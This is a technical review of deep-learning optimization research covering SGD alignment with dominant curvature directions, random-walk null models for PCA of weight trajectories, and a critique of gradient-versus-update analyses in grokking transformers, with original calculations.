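Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, turn this balance into a condition on the learning rate for any quadratic loss. Song is also one of the authors. For a single direction with curvature $\lambda$, distance $c$ from the valley floor and noise variance $\kappa^2$ in the slope, their condition for a step to reduce the loss on average simplifies to

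$$\eta < \frac{2\lambda c^2}{\lambda^2c^2 + \kappa^2}.$$

In the toy valley at $y = 1$ and $x = 0.023$, the limit is 0.0001 for $x$ and about 0.32 for $y$. The learning rate equals the limit for $x$, where a step makes no average progress, and is far below the limit for $y$. If $x$ is 0.01, its limit drops to 0.00002 and a step along $x$ raises the loss on average. Far from the valley floor, the same step would lower the loss. Song and colleagues switched to Dom-SGD only after alignment had set in, so their experiment doesn't show that the steep directions were useless at the start of training.

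Deng and colleagues also explain how the alignment develops. From a large enough starting point, it first falls as the weights drop to the valley floor, then rises as noise becomes the main influence. If the noise is equally strong in every direction and the learning rate is small, the squared alignment settles near the dominant directions' share of the total curvature. Their simulations used 500 parameters, with 50 dominant directions. If the curvatures were equal within each group, that share would be $250/700$, or 36%, with dominant directions five times as sharp as the rest, and $5{,}000/5{,}450$, or 92%, with dominant directions 100 times as sharp.

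The condition for a single step holds exactly for a quadratic loss. The results on alignment need stronger assumptions. They require the number of dominant directions to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas a ten-class network has about ten such directions regardless of its size. A quadratic loss also has the same curvature everywhere, unlike the loss of a real network.

### Large steps and other optimizers

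Alignment can also appear without batch noise if the learning rate is large. On a quadratic loss, each step of full-batch descent multiplies the position along a direction by $1-\eta\lambda$. Once the curvature $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the position swings across the minimum and moves farther from it at each step. In neural networks, the sharpness often climbs to about $2/\eta$ and stays near it, which is called the edge of stability. Song and colleagues trained the fully connected network with full-batch descent at a learning rate of 0.1. When the sharpness reached $2/\eta = 20$, the alignment jumped to nearly 1. Again, the network trained successfully on the bulk component but not on the dominant component.

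With momentum or Adam, the update is less aligned with the dominant subspace than the gradient is under SGD. In the same network, the update's alignment was between 0.5 and 0.8 with momentum and between 0.05 and 0.5 with Adam. This fits the earlier example of a narrow valley, where averaging cancelled the slopes across the valley and rescaling enlarged the step along it. A researcher who measured Adam's updates could miss the concentration in the dominant subspace that is clear in the gradients. Projecting these updates onto the dominant subspace still stopped the loss from falling.

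In *BSFA*, a separate group (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main result with a 2-million-parameter transformer trained on film-review sentences. The loss fell with the bulk component but not with the dominant one. They also scaled the components separately after 4,000 steps. Rescaling the dominant component hardly affected the speed of training, but enlarging it caused spikes in the loss. Tripling the bulk component made training much faster, while tripling both components made it diverge.

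For larger models, they estimated the dominant subspace by principal component analysis of recent updates, since updates oscillate most along the steep directions. Shrinking the update components in that subspace and enlarging the rest trained language models with 72 million and 134 million parameters about twice as fast as AdamW. The leading update directions in such a run may therefore be the ones that contribute least to lowering the loss.

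*AMUSE* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strengths of the components of each weight matrix's update. On 5,000 handwritten digits, Muon's updates had a much smaller dominant component than those of SGD or AdamW. Song and Yun co-wrote *AMUSE*, so it extends the original group's work rather than checking it independently.

### A role in controlling sharpness

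The dominant component may still affect training by changing the curvature. In the fully connected network, Song and colleagues found that sharpness fell under Dom-SGD and rose faster under Bulk-SGD than under ordinary SGD.

A third parameter in the toy valley shows how this can happen. The example is original. Suppose $z$ controls how narrow the valley is:

$$L = \tfrac12\left(1000(1+z)x^2 + y^2\right), \quad \text{starting at } z = 0.$$

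On the valley floor, where $x = 0$, the slope for $z$ is zero. Away from the floor it is $500x^2$, and the jitter keeps this at about 0.26 on average. SGD therefore lowers $z$ and widens the valley, while full-batch descent stops changing $z$ once it reaches the floor.

Because the curvature depends on $z$, the sharpest direction tilts slightly away from the $x$-axis, to about $(1, x)$ in the coordinates $(x, z)$. The dominant component of the gradient then has a $z$-slope of about $1000x^2$, or 0.53 on average, and the bulk component has the remaining −0.26. Steps along the dominant component widen the valley and steps along the bulk component narrow it, as they do in the network.

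*Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (2026) develops this idea for real networks. It averages the gradient over the jitter in the dominant directions and derives a correction term that lowers the sharpness. Adding this term to full-batch descent made its sharpness change over training more like it does under SGD. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a correlation between noise and sharpness would be, because the experiment added the proposed effect without the noise.

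*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) applies similar reasoning to large learning rates, where SGD settles at a sharpness below $2/\eta$. It puts the gap at

$$\Delta S = \frac{\eta\,\beta\,\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha},$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the noise along the sharpest direction, $\alpha$ is the rate at which training would otherwise increase the sharpness, and $\beta$ is the strength of the restoring effect. Doubling the noise variance doubles the gap. Experiments on four kinds of network confirmed the predicted scaling with batch size.

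However, noise doesn't always favour flatter solutions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a simple model exactly and finds that SGD has no built-in preference for flat or sharp solutions. When the noise in the training labels is equally strong in all directions, linear networks reach the minimum sharpness, but the sharpness grows as the noise becomes more uneven. The dominant component may therefore flatten the loss more on some datasets than on others.

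### What survives of the 2018 claim

Song and colleagues reproduced the earlier measurements, finding about as many large eigenvalues as classes and gradients that soon aligned with the corresponding directions under SGD. But their experiments contradict the conclusion that learning happens there. In every network they tested, the loss stopped falling when they kept only the component of each update along those directions.

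Their description of the bulk subspace as the place where learning happens does little to identify which directions matter, because in a network with 90,000 parameters and ten classes, that subspace has 89,990 dimensions. The failure of Dom-SGD also doesn't rule out training in a small subspace chosen some other way. Song and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers used principal component analysis of the weights along a training path to find 15 dimensions, then trained ResNet8 within them.

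The toy valley shows why measuring weights can lead to a different conclusion from measuring gradients. Once $x$ is just jittering, each update moves it by about 0.01 and moves $y$ steadily by only 0.0001. Between two distant checkpoints, $x$ differs by about $\sqrt2 \times 0.023 = 0.032$ however many steps separate them, while the movement in $y$ accumulates and reaches the same size after roughly 330 steps. The difference between checkpoints 25 steps apart therefore points mostly across the valley. Over 10,000 steps, $y$ moves by 0.63 and $x$ by only about 0.02, so the displacement points almost straight along the floor.

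## Accumulated weight change and what a random walk would show

In the toy valley, the displacement over a long run points in a direction that contributes little to any single gradient. In a February 2026 paper on drift, Xu looks for such a direction in a transformer and finds one component that holds about four fifths of the squared displacement. A random walk gives nearly the same share, even though it has no preferred direction.

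### One component in a 51-million-parameter transformer

The eight-block transformer trained for 10,000 steps with AdamW on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. Xu replaced a tenth of the training sequences with a memory test that required the model to recall a value paired with an earlier codeword, and doubled the test's weight in the loss at step 4,000. The loss on unseen stories fell steadily from about 10 to 1.2. Accuracy on the memory test swung between 0.40 and 0.78 in one run and between 0.20 and 0.67 in a second run with a different random seed.

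Xu saved the weights every 200 steps and analysed the attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold about 25.2 million of the parameters. For each block, Xu used the displacements $\theta(t)-\theta(0)$ as the rows of a matrix, without centring them. The first component, which Xu calls the backbone, accounts for 78–81% of the squared displacement in every block of both runs.

During the first 1,900 steps, the updates between neighbouring checkpoints have absolute cosine similarities of 0.15–0.32 with this component. Gradients from single batches are almost perpendicular to it. Xu concludes that AdamW creates the direction by accumulating weak but persistent tendencies in the gradients.

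The component captures little of the model's most visible change in behaviour. Xu took the difference in weights between a checkpoint with high accuracy on the memory test and a nearby one with low accuracy. This difference has a cosine of 0.20–0.31 with the component, so the component accounts for 4–10% of the difference's squared length.

### Changing the optimizer

To test whether AdamW is responsible, Xu varied $\beta_2$, which sets how quickly past squared gradients decay in the optimizer's running average, in runs of 4,000 steps. Xu calculated the first component's share twice, once from the raw displacements and once after scaling each one to length 1 so that the long displacements late in training would not dominate.

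| $\beta_2$ | Share, raw | Share, scaled rows | Distance moved | Best memory-test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 83.1% | 68.8% | 120 | 0.951 |
| 0.95 | 82.5% | 68.3% | 123 | 0.939 |
| 0.90 | 80.8% | 66.7% | 128 | 0.814 |
| 0.80 | 79.0% | 63.8% | 141 | 0.682 |
| 0 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 160,000 | 0.005 |

The share with scaled rows falls as accuracy falls, but the raw share stays between 79% and 83% even in the run that failed completely, so a high raw share does not show that a model has learned anything.

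Setting $\beta_2 = 0$ in Adam makes $s_t$ equal to the latest squared gradient, so the optimizer still divides by the gradient's size but uses only the latest batch to estimate it. A parameter's step can then become enormous whenever its latest gradient is close to zero, which would explain the distance of 160,000. The run therefore tests erratic rescaling, although Xu describes it as training without rescaling.

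The effect on alignment also depends on the choice of component. At $\beta_2 = 0$, the average cosine between updates and the component computed from the whole run fell from 0.23 to 0.10. With components computed from a rolling window, the cosine hardly changed (0.244 to 0.238).

Xu also replaced AdamW with SGD. The shares and distances below cover steps 600 to 2,000.

| Optimizer | Loss on unseen text after 4,000 steps | First component's share | Distance moved |
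|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.59 | 61.5% | 113.7 |
| SGD | 8.12 | 100% | 40.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.10 | 100% | 54.2 |

Under SGD, the smaller components seen under AdamW disappear, but a single direction dominates even more than it does under AdamW. Xu's claim that SGD eliminates the structure is therefore only partly right. Both SGD models also trained poorly, so the SGD and AdamW runs differ in how much the model learned as well as in the optimizer.

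Weight decay can account for almost all the movement in the SGD runs, according to a calculation made for this report. Xu capped the length of each gradient at 1, and the learning rate without momentum was at most 0.001. Over 1,400 steps, the gradients could therefore have moved the weights by at most 1.4, out of a total movement of 40.2.

The same distance gives an estimate of the weights' starting length, $L$. At the full learning rate, decay shrank the weights by $0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.05\%$ per step. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 1,500 steps, so the first 600 steps count as 120 at the full rate and the next 1,400 as about 1,120. If the gradients contributed nothing,

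$$L\,e^{-0.06}\left(1-e^{-0.56}\right) = 40.2, \qquad L \approx 100 .$$

In the run with momentum, the settings made decay ten times as strong, $0.01 \times 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5\%$ per step. Decay alone would then move the weights by

$$100\,e^{-0.6}\left(1-e^{-5.6}\right) \approx 55,$$

which is very close to the reported 54.2. Weights that shrink towards zero move in a straight line, so a share of 100% is what decay would produce. Because decay was also ten times as strong as in the AdamW run, this comparison can't isolate the effect of AdamW's rescaling.

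### A random walk in many dimensions

A null model is a process without the structure of interest. Applying an analysis to it shows what the analysis would report even if that structure were absent. For displacement, a natural choice is a random walk, in which every step has a new random direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out the principal components of random walks in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*.

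In millions of dimensions, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another. If every step has length 1, the inner product of two positions is the number of steps they share, so $\langle x_i, x_j\rangle \approx \min(i,j)$. For three steps, the matrix of inner products is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&2&2\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Consider a walk that starts at the origin and takes three steps of length 1, each at right angles to the others. The matrix of dot products between the three positions it reaches has eigenvalues 5.05, 0.64 and 0.31, so the first component has $5.05/6 = 84\%$ of the total, even though no two steps share a direction. The positions are alike because each contains all the steps before it. After 50 such steps, the last two positions have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{49/50} = 0.99$.

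Over a long walk, let time run from 0 to 1, and let $u(t)$ be the walk's coordinate along a component. Without centring, $u$ satisfies

$$\lambda u(t) = \int_0^1 \min(s,t)\,u(s)\,ds .$$

Differentiating twice gives $\lambda u'' = -u$, whose solutions are sine and cosine waves. Subtracting the average position, as standard PCA does, selects the waves that are flat at both ends, $u_k(t) = \cos(k\pi t)$, with eigenvalues $1/(k^2\pi^2)$. The eigenvalues add up to $1/6$, so component $k$ has a share of

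$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first component accounts for 61% of the variation, the second 15% and the third 7%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein obtain the same formula from the matrix, and their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matches the formula. Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, had already found the 61% figure while studying the evolution of influenza viruses.

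For a random walk, the coordinate along the first principal component follows half a cosine wave, moving smoothly from one extreme to the other. A smooth curve is therefore no better evidence of steady learning than a large share of variance on that component. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) makes a similar point about PCA of a model's outputs, where the first component mostly tracks how far training has progressed.

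The result requires only that the steps spread over many more dimensions than there are steps, so movement can be unequal across directions. Momentum doesn't change the share of variance each component explains in a long walk, but a constant drift does. With enough steps, the first component aligns with the drift.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also compared the walk with ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. They recorded its weights throughout 150,000 training steps and randomly projected them into 30,000 dimensions. Most components resembled those of a random walk, but the first was larger, especially late in training. They concluded ResNet-50 moved like a random walk with a large drift.

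### The starting point, row scaling and the learning rate

Xu measured displacement from the starting weights without centring it, so the 61% figure, which assumes centring, is the wrong comparison. The correct figures require a further calculation, which is original to this report.

Without centring, the walk has to begin at zero, so $u(0) = 0$. Differentiating the equation for $u$ once shows that its slope is zero at the end. The solutions are $u_k(t) = \sin\big((k-\tfrac12)\pi t\big)$, with eigenvalues $4/\big((2k-1)^2\pi^2\big)$. These add up to $\int_0^1 t\,dt = \tfrac12$, so the shares are

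$$\frac{8}{\pi^2(2k-1)^2}.$$

This gives 81% for the first component and 9% for the second. For exactly 50 checkpoints, the first share is still 81%.

Scaling every row to length 1 changes $\min(s,t)$ to $\min(s,t)/\sqrt{st}$. Writing $u(t) = g(t)/\sqrt t$ turns the equation into

$$\lambda g''(t) = -\frac{g(t)}{t}, \qquad g(0) = 0, \quad g'(1) = 0 .$$

Its solution is $g(t) = \sqrt t\,J_1\big(2\sqrt{t/\lambda}\big)$, where $J_1$ is a Bessel function, which resembles a fading wave. The condition at $t = 1$ becomes $J_0(2/\sqrt\lambda) = 0$. The first two zeros of $J_0$ are at 2.405 and 5.520, and the eigenvalues now sum to 1, so the shares are $4/2.405^2 = 69\%$ and $4/5.520^2 = 13\%$. Xu reports 71–72% and 12%.

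AdamW's steps also vary in length because the learning rate changes. In Xu's run, the learning rate rises for 1,500 steps and then falls along a cosine curve to a floor, which is 10% of the peak according to the optimizer comparison. Replacing $\min(s,t)$ with $V(\min(s,t))$, where $V(t)$ is the sum of the squared learning rates up to step $t$, accounts for these changes. The third column below comes from solving this version numerically at 8 to 20 evenly spaced times.

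| Analysis | Equal random steps | Random steps that follow the learning rate | Xu's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, raw | 81% | about 89% | 78–81% |
| Whole run, scaled rows | 69% | about 72% | 71–72% |
| Steps 0 to 4,000, scaled rows | 69% | about 55% | 59–60% |
| Steps 4,000 to 10,000, scaled rows | 69% | about 82% | 81–82% |

Xu explains the rise from 60% to 81% by saying that the optimizer settled into a narrower path after the memory test was given more weight. But the learning rate alone would produce a rise of about that size. While the steps are growing, each position depends mostly on recent steps, so the positions differ. Once the steps shrink, later positions are nearly the same.

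The raw share fits less well. Random steps scaled by the learning rate should give about 89%, but Xu's runs gave 78–81%, so the close match with equal-sized steps is partly luck. Neither random walk includes weight decay, which gradually erases earlier movement and steadily shrinks the starting weights. A closer null model would run AdamW on random gradients with the same schedule and weight decay.

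The model learned to predict stories, so these results don't mean that training was a random walk. But movement with no direction could also produce a share of about 80%, so we can't use that share to tell learning from undirected movement.

### Testing a direction on the steps that produced it

Xu's updates align with the first component at 0.15–0.32, hundreds of times the chance level for a block of 3.1 million parameters. But Xu calculated the component from displacements that are sums of these same updates, and the chance level applies only when the update and the component are unrelated.

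The component must therefore align with at least some of the updates. If it is a combination of 50 perpendicular updates, its squared cosines with them add up to 1, so they average $1/50$, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.14 regardless of the number of parameters.

The exact pattern for a random walk is another original calculation. The first component is $v = \frac1\sigma\sum_j u_j x_j$, where $u_j$ are the entries of the first eigenvector, scaled to length 1, and $\sigma^2$ is the eigenvalue. Position $x_j$ contains step $i$ whenever $j \ge i$, so a step of length $\ell_i$ has a cosine with $v$ of

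$$\frac{\ell_i}{\sigma}\sum_{j\ge i}u_j .$$

For $T$ steps of length 1, $u_j \approx \sqrt{2/T}\,\sin(\pi j/2T)$ and $\sigma \approx 2T/\pi$, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac2T}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi i}{2T}\right).$$

With $T = 50$, the random walk's cosine starts at 0.20, falls to 0.14 halfway through and reaches zero at the end. If the step sizes follow Xu's learning rate, the cosine peaks at about 0.26 near step 1,600, just after the learning rate reaches its maximum. The cosine for Xu's actual updates peaks at 0.32 near step 1,700. This is somewhat higher than the random walk's peak, but a random walk with no persistent direction can still account for most of the peak's height and timing.

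Moore and Ahmed describe a way to avoid this bias while still detecting real structure. They calculated the components from the first half of a random walk in 100 dimensions and measured the variation along them in the second half. The first component then lost most of its dominance. When they split the second half into short pieces and averaged the results, the variation was about the same in every direction. When they made the movement ten times as large in 14 of the dimensions, they found 14 components with more variation than the rest using the same test.

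### One gradient compared with 200 updates

Xu's main evidence that AdamW creates the component is the contrast between gradients and updates. But each gradient comes from one batch, while each update is the sum of 200 steps.

Adding steps together increases alignment even if the steps are independent. Suppose 200 perpendicular steps of equal length each have a small cosine $c$ with some direction. Their projections add up to $200c$, but their sum is only $\sqrt{200}$ times as long as one step. The cosine of the sum is therefore

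$$\frac{200c}{\sqrt{200}} = \sqrt{200}\,c \approx 14c .$$

In a random walk of 10,000 steps, a single step has a cosine of at most $\sqrt{2/10{,}000} = 0.014$ with the first component, while a sum of 200 steps reaches 0.20. Xu's discussion reports a 20- to 30-fold gap between gradients and updates. Summing 200 steps could alone account for a factor of 14.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper gives two different values for the gradients' cosines. They are 0.008–0.012 in the discussion but about 0.0004 in a plot for one block. The lower value would make the gap several hundredfold. Some of the difference may arise because the discussion refers to components from rolling windows and the plot to the component from the whole run. The plotted value is at the chance level for that block, as expected for a noisy gradient that wasn't used to calculate the component.

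A fair comparison would sum the raw gradients from the same 200 steps and project the result onto a component calculated from other steps. If the summed gradients aligned with the component as well as the update did, the alignment would come from adding steps together, regardless of the optimizer. If only the update aligned, the cause would have to be momentum, rescaling or weight decay. By April 2026, Xu had come to prefer gradients to updates for finding the directions that matter to a task.

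### What a random walk leaves unexplained

Three of Xu's findings don't fit a plain random walk. One is that the cosine between the updates and the component is negative until about step 5,100 and positive afterwards, levelling off at about 0.11. The component's sign is arbitrary, but the change in the cosine's sign means that the weights began to move back along the component. In a plain random walk, the formula gives cosines that shrink towards zero without changing sign.

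The early and late parts of training are also related. Xu calculated one component from steps 0 to 4,000 and another from steps 4,000 to 10,000, measuring the later displacement from step 4,000. The cosine between the two is 0.32 in both runs. The two periods share no steps, so in a random walk the typical cosine in 25.2 million dimensions would be $0.8/\sqrt{25{,}200{,}000} = 0.00016$. Xu emphasises that the angle is 71 degrees and describes a large turn, but the components are far more closely aligned than they would be in a random walk.

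Weight decay could help explain both findings. Between steps 4,000 and 10,000, it would remove about $1-e^{-1.16} = 69\%$ of the weights' values at step 4,000, including the movement accumulated by then. The later displacement would therefore include a large component opposite to the earlier one. A random walk with weight decay could reverse direction in this way and produce a sizeable cosine between the two displacements.

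The strongest evidence of persistent movement comes from the updates. Xu applied singular value decomposition to windows of ten successive updates. In 56 of 72 windows, the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values was between the first and second, with a mean of 2.17 and a peak of 5.90. Independent random updates of equal length would give a ratio of almost exactly 1. Xu's learning rate changes too slowly within a window to affect this ratio much.

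An original calculation converts the ratio into a similarity between updates. If ten updates of equal length all have a cosine of $r$ with one another, the squared singular values are $1+9r$ for the first component and $1-r$ for the rest. Setting

$$\frac{1+9r}{1-r} = 2.17^2 = 4.71$$

gives $r = 0.27$. Momentum can't explain this, because it mostly averages over the last ten or so steps and the updates are 200 steps apart.

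Weight decay explains only a little of it. At the full learning rate, 200 steps of decay would move weights of length 100 by about 10, while random steps would move them by about $0.001 \times \sqrt{200} \times \sqrt{25{,}200{,}000} = 71$. Decay would then give $r \approx (10/71)^2 = 0.02$ and a ratio of about 1.1. The updates therefore seem to share a direction that comes from the gradients, although the ratio doesn't show what the model learned in that direction.

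### Random-walk tests in other papers

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026), another paper from February, does use a random walk as a null model. It studies transformers with about 290,000 parameters on six kinds of modular arithmetic, and analyses each attention matrix separately, with centring. The first component accounts for 68–83% of the variation, and Xu reports that the grokking runs exceed the random walk by 5 to 20 standard deviations. This is better evidence of directed movement than the 80% in the larger model, because a random walk would give 61% for centred data. It doesn't show that the direction is useful, because the grokking runs used strong weight decay, which could cause directed movement by itself and isn't included in a plain random walk.

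*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) uses four random seeds for the 51-million-parameter model and compares windows of updates with independent noise. The ratio between the second and third singular values peaks at 1.75 on average, while the noise model predicts about 1. A longer paper by Xu from March repeats the figures of 2.17 and 5.90 with a similar null model. These comparisons support the finding that updates share directions, but they don't test the 78–81% share of displacement, because that share comes from adding the updates together.

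*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) compares how far the weights moved with what a random walk would show, using one layer of OpenCoder, a language model for programming. Under an Adam-type optimizer with learning rate $\eta$, a parameter taking independent steps should move about $\eta\sqrt D$ in $D$ steps. Over 1,000 steps, the layer's three matrices moved 0.51–0.67 times that distance. Over intervals of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the ratio fell from 0.65 early in training to 0.30 late, so successive steps increasingly cancelled each other.

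The same test applied to Xu's AdamW run is an original calculation. Between steps 600 and 2,000, the squared learning rates add up to about 0.00097, so 25.2 million parameters taking random steps would move a total of

$$\sqrt{0.00097} \times \sqrt{25{,}200{,}000} \approx 156 .$$

They moved 113.7, or 0.73 times as far. If every parameter had moved by the full learning rate in the same direction at every step, the distance would have been about 5,600. Most of the individual steps cancelled, though the movement may still have a directed part, as the ratio of 2.17 suggests.

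Component counts should also be compared with those for a random walk. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) optimised a single input vector so that a fixed language model would reproduce a given text, and lengthened the text one token at a time. For each text, 30 to 100 components captured 99% of the variation in the vector's path, in spaces of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, and they describe these paths as low-dimensional. But according to Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, about 66 components capture 99% of the variation in a long random walk, so a count in this range doesn't by itself show that a path keeps to a few preferred directions.

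## One run analysed through updates and through gradients

Researchers can compare updates and gradients more directly by recording both from one run and testing their directions against the same measure of what the network has learned. Xu did this in late April 2026 with small transformers that grok modular arithmetic. The leading gradient directions scored more than ten times as high as the leading update directions, and Xu concluded that the gradient is the right object to analyse. The difference appeared with every random seed, but Xu's way of measuring features favours gradients.

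### Two sets of directions from the same checkpoints

Xu trained the networks on arithmetic modulo 97 with a weight decay of 1 and analysed only the attention weights. The update directions are the top three singular vectors of a sliding window of 20 checkpoint differences. For the gradient directions, Xu replaced each difference with the gradient at that checkpoint on the fixed batch and left the rest of the method unchanged. This gives three directions of each kind, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, throughout training.

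### Centroids as a measure of features

Features are the characteristics of an input that a network uses to produce its answer. Much interpretability research looks for them as directions in the network's activations. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) look instead at how the network's output responds to small changes in its input.

A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies one simple linear rule in each. The earlier two-weight network, with $w = 0.5$ and $v = 3$, multiplies every positive input by 1.5 and turns every negative input into zero, so it has two regions, with slopes of 1.5 and 0. In a network with several inputs and outputs, the slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian, $J$, with one row per output and one column per input. The centroid is the sum of its rows:

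$$\mu(x) = J(x)^\top \mathbf{1}.$$

For example, a network with two inputs and three outputs might have the rows $(1, 2)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ at some input. Its centroid there is their sum, $(4, 2)$. Researchers can compute the same sum for transformers, but it summarises their behaviour near the input only approximately, because transformers are smooth rather than piecewise linear.

The hypothesis is that features appear as linear directions among the centroids. Walker and colleagues tested it on pictures of clothing tinted in ten colours, varying how closely the colour matched the type of clothing. A linear classifier could read the colour from the activations even when the colour was random and therefore useless for the task. It could read the colour from the centroids only to the extent that the colour helped with the task. They also trained linear classifiers on a language model's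 centroids or activations to tell likely text from unlikely text. The classifiers trained on centroids were better at separating true statements from false ones.

Centroids are therefore a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know what a network uses, rather than everything it encodes. They do not fully describe a region, however, because its boundaries also depend on its radius, which Walker and colleagues left for later work.

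Xu used a simpler version that takes only the row for the right answer instead of adding up the rows for all 97 possible answers. That row gives the slopes of the right answer's score with respect to the embedding (the list of numbers that represents the input inside the network). When Xu compared the two versions at three checkpoints, they needed similar numbers of principal components to capture 90% of the variation: 62 and 76 at the start, 96 and 88 midway, and 23 and 18 after grokking. Their first components had a cosine similarity of 0.79 at the end of training but only 0.04 midway, so Xu leaves open whether the results hold for the original centroid in the middle of training.

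### The coupling ratio

The coupling ratio compares how much the centroids change along a chosen direction with how much they change along a random one:

$$R_k = \frac{S(v_k)}{\text{average of } S(r) \text{ over random directions } r}.$$

Here $S(v)$ is the size of the change in the centroids, $\mu(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \mu(\theta)$, when the attention weights move a small distance $\varepsilon$ along $v$. A ratio of 1 means the chosen direction affects the centroids no more than a typical random direction does.

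Xu first trained separate networks on four arithmetic operations, with three random seeds each. The table gives the highest ratios reached during training.

| Operation | Update directions | Gradient directions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | about 9, the highest of the four | in the range of 100–330 |
| Multiplication | about 3, the lowest of the four | 327, 101 and 217 for the three seeds |
| Subtraction | in the range of 3–9 | 259, 126 and 189 for the three seeds |
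| All four operations | about 3–9 | about 100–330 |

The lowest listed peak for gradients, 101, is 11 times the highest for updates. With updates, multiplication appeared to have the weakest link between weight changes and features, but with gradients its average peak was 215, compared with 191 for subtraction. A researcher who recorded only updates might have spent time explaining why multiplication was different.

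Xu also suggested that the operations differ less when measured through gradients, with the gap between the strongest and weakest shrinking from 2.6-fold to 1.8-fold. Three seeds are too few to support this, as Xu acknowledges. Multiplication alone varies more than threefold between seeds, and it is stronger than subtraction in two seeds but weaker in the third.

### Four tasks in one network

Xu next trained a single transformer on all four operations, with shared inner layers and a separate output layer for each task. The network learned all four, yet the leading update directions had ratios of at most 1. The updates therefore suggested that no directions were especially important for the network's features.

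Xu then computed a separate gradient for each task at every checkpoint, found the leading directions of each task's gradients, and measured the centroids for the same task. The ratios rose during training to a headline range of about 20–45. Subtraction had the highest, at about 45. Multiplication had the lowest, at about 12–22 across its three directions, which is partly below the headline range.

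This result doesn't support Xu's conclusion that all four tasks have stronger feature directions in the shared network than in a network trained on one task. Xu compares the shared network's gradient ratios of 20–45 with addition's update ratio of 9 in a single-task network. When both ratios come from gradients, the single-task networks have the higher ones, at 100–330.

Either or both of two changes could explain why the ratio rose from 1 to 20 or more. Xu replaced updates with gradients, and also replaced a combined direction for all tasks with a separate one for each. Separating the effects of these changes would take four measurements, one for each combination, and Xu reports two of them.

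| | All tasks combined | One task at a time |
|---|---|---|
| **Updates** | at most 1 | not reported |
| **Gradients** | not reported | about 20–45 |

Xu attributes the failure of the updates mainly to the tasks' gradients cancelling when added together. But the single-task networks have no other tasks' gradients to cause cancellation, and switching from updates to gradients still raised their ratios at least 11-fold, and about 70-fold for multiplication. The switch alone could therefore account for the whole rise in the shared network.

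*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026), an earlier study of similar transformers trained on addition and multiplication together, gives some idea of how strongly the tasks conflict. With a weight decay of 1, the gradients of the two tasks had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.38, so they partly agreed. With a weight decay of 0.5, the similarities ranged from −0.17 to 0.18.

These figures allow a rough original estimate for four tasks. If four gradients have equal lengths and each pair has a cosine similarity of $c$, the cosine between their total and any one of them is

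$$\frac{1+3c}{\sqrt{4+12c}} = \frac{\sqrt{1+3c}}{2}.$$

For $c = 0.3$ this is 0.69, and even for $c = -0.17$ it is 0.35. The combined gradient would still point substantially towards each task's own gradient, and should have a ratio well above 1. Cancellation is therefore unlikely to explain a ratio as low as 1, unless AdamW makes the conflict worse. The estimate could fail if the four tasks conflict more than those two did, or if one task's gradient is much longer than the rest.

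Measuring the combined gradient would resolve much of this question. It would take little extra computation if the training loss is the sum of the task losses, because the combined gradient is then the sum of the task gradients, which Xu had already computed. A high ratio would show that the updates failed because of something the optimizer does or because of the time they span, while a ratio near 1 would support Xu's explanation.

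The remaining measurement takes more work. A researcher could copy the network and its optimizer at each checkpoint, train the copy briefly on one task, and record the change in its weights. The copied optimizer would still hold momentum from all four tasks, so the first few updates would partly reflect the other three.

### Why gradients have an advantage on this measure

Gradients and centroids both contain slopes of the network's scores, gradients with respect to the weights and centroids with respect to the input. Moving the weights along the gradient changes the scores quickly, so it also tends to change how the scores depend on the input.

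In the two-weight network, the advantage is complete. For a positive input $x$, the output is $vwx$, so the centroid is $vw$. The following calculation is original:

$$\text{slopes of the centroid for } (w, v) = (v, w) = (3, 0.5),$$

$$\text{gradient of the loss} = \text{error} \times x \times (v, w) = 2 \times 2 \times (3, 0.5) = (12, 2).$$

The two are parallel, so no direction changes the centroid faster than the gradient. This would be true for any positive input and any wrong answer, even in a network with random weights.

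AdamW's first step from the same point does worse. Without weight decay, the step is proportional to $(-1, -1)$. A weight decay of 1 subtracts the weights, $(0.5, 3)$, from this, so the full step is proportional to $(-1.5, -4)$. In two dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of $2/\pi \approx 0.64$ with any fixed direction. If $S$ is the length of the change, dividing each cosine by 0.64 gives the coupling ratio.

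| Direction | Cosine with the centroid's slopes, ignoring sign | Coupling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| First step without weight decay | 0.81 | 1.28 |
| First step with weight decay | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The gradient has the highest ratio possible with two weights, while the full update has a lower ratio than a random direction. This order matches Xu's results, although this network has only one input, has taken one step and has no features to find.

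Part of this carries over to larger networks. In a ReLU network without constant terms, each score equals its slopes times the input, $f(x) = \sum_i \mu_i x_i$, where $\mu$ is the centroid for that score alone. Differentiating with respect to the weights gives

$$\nabla_\theta f(x) = \sum_i x_i\, \nabla_\theta \mu_i(x).$$

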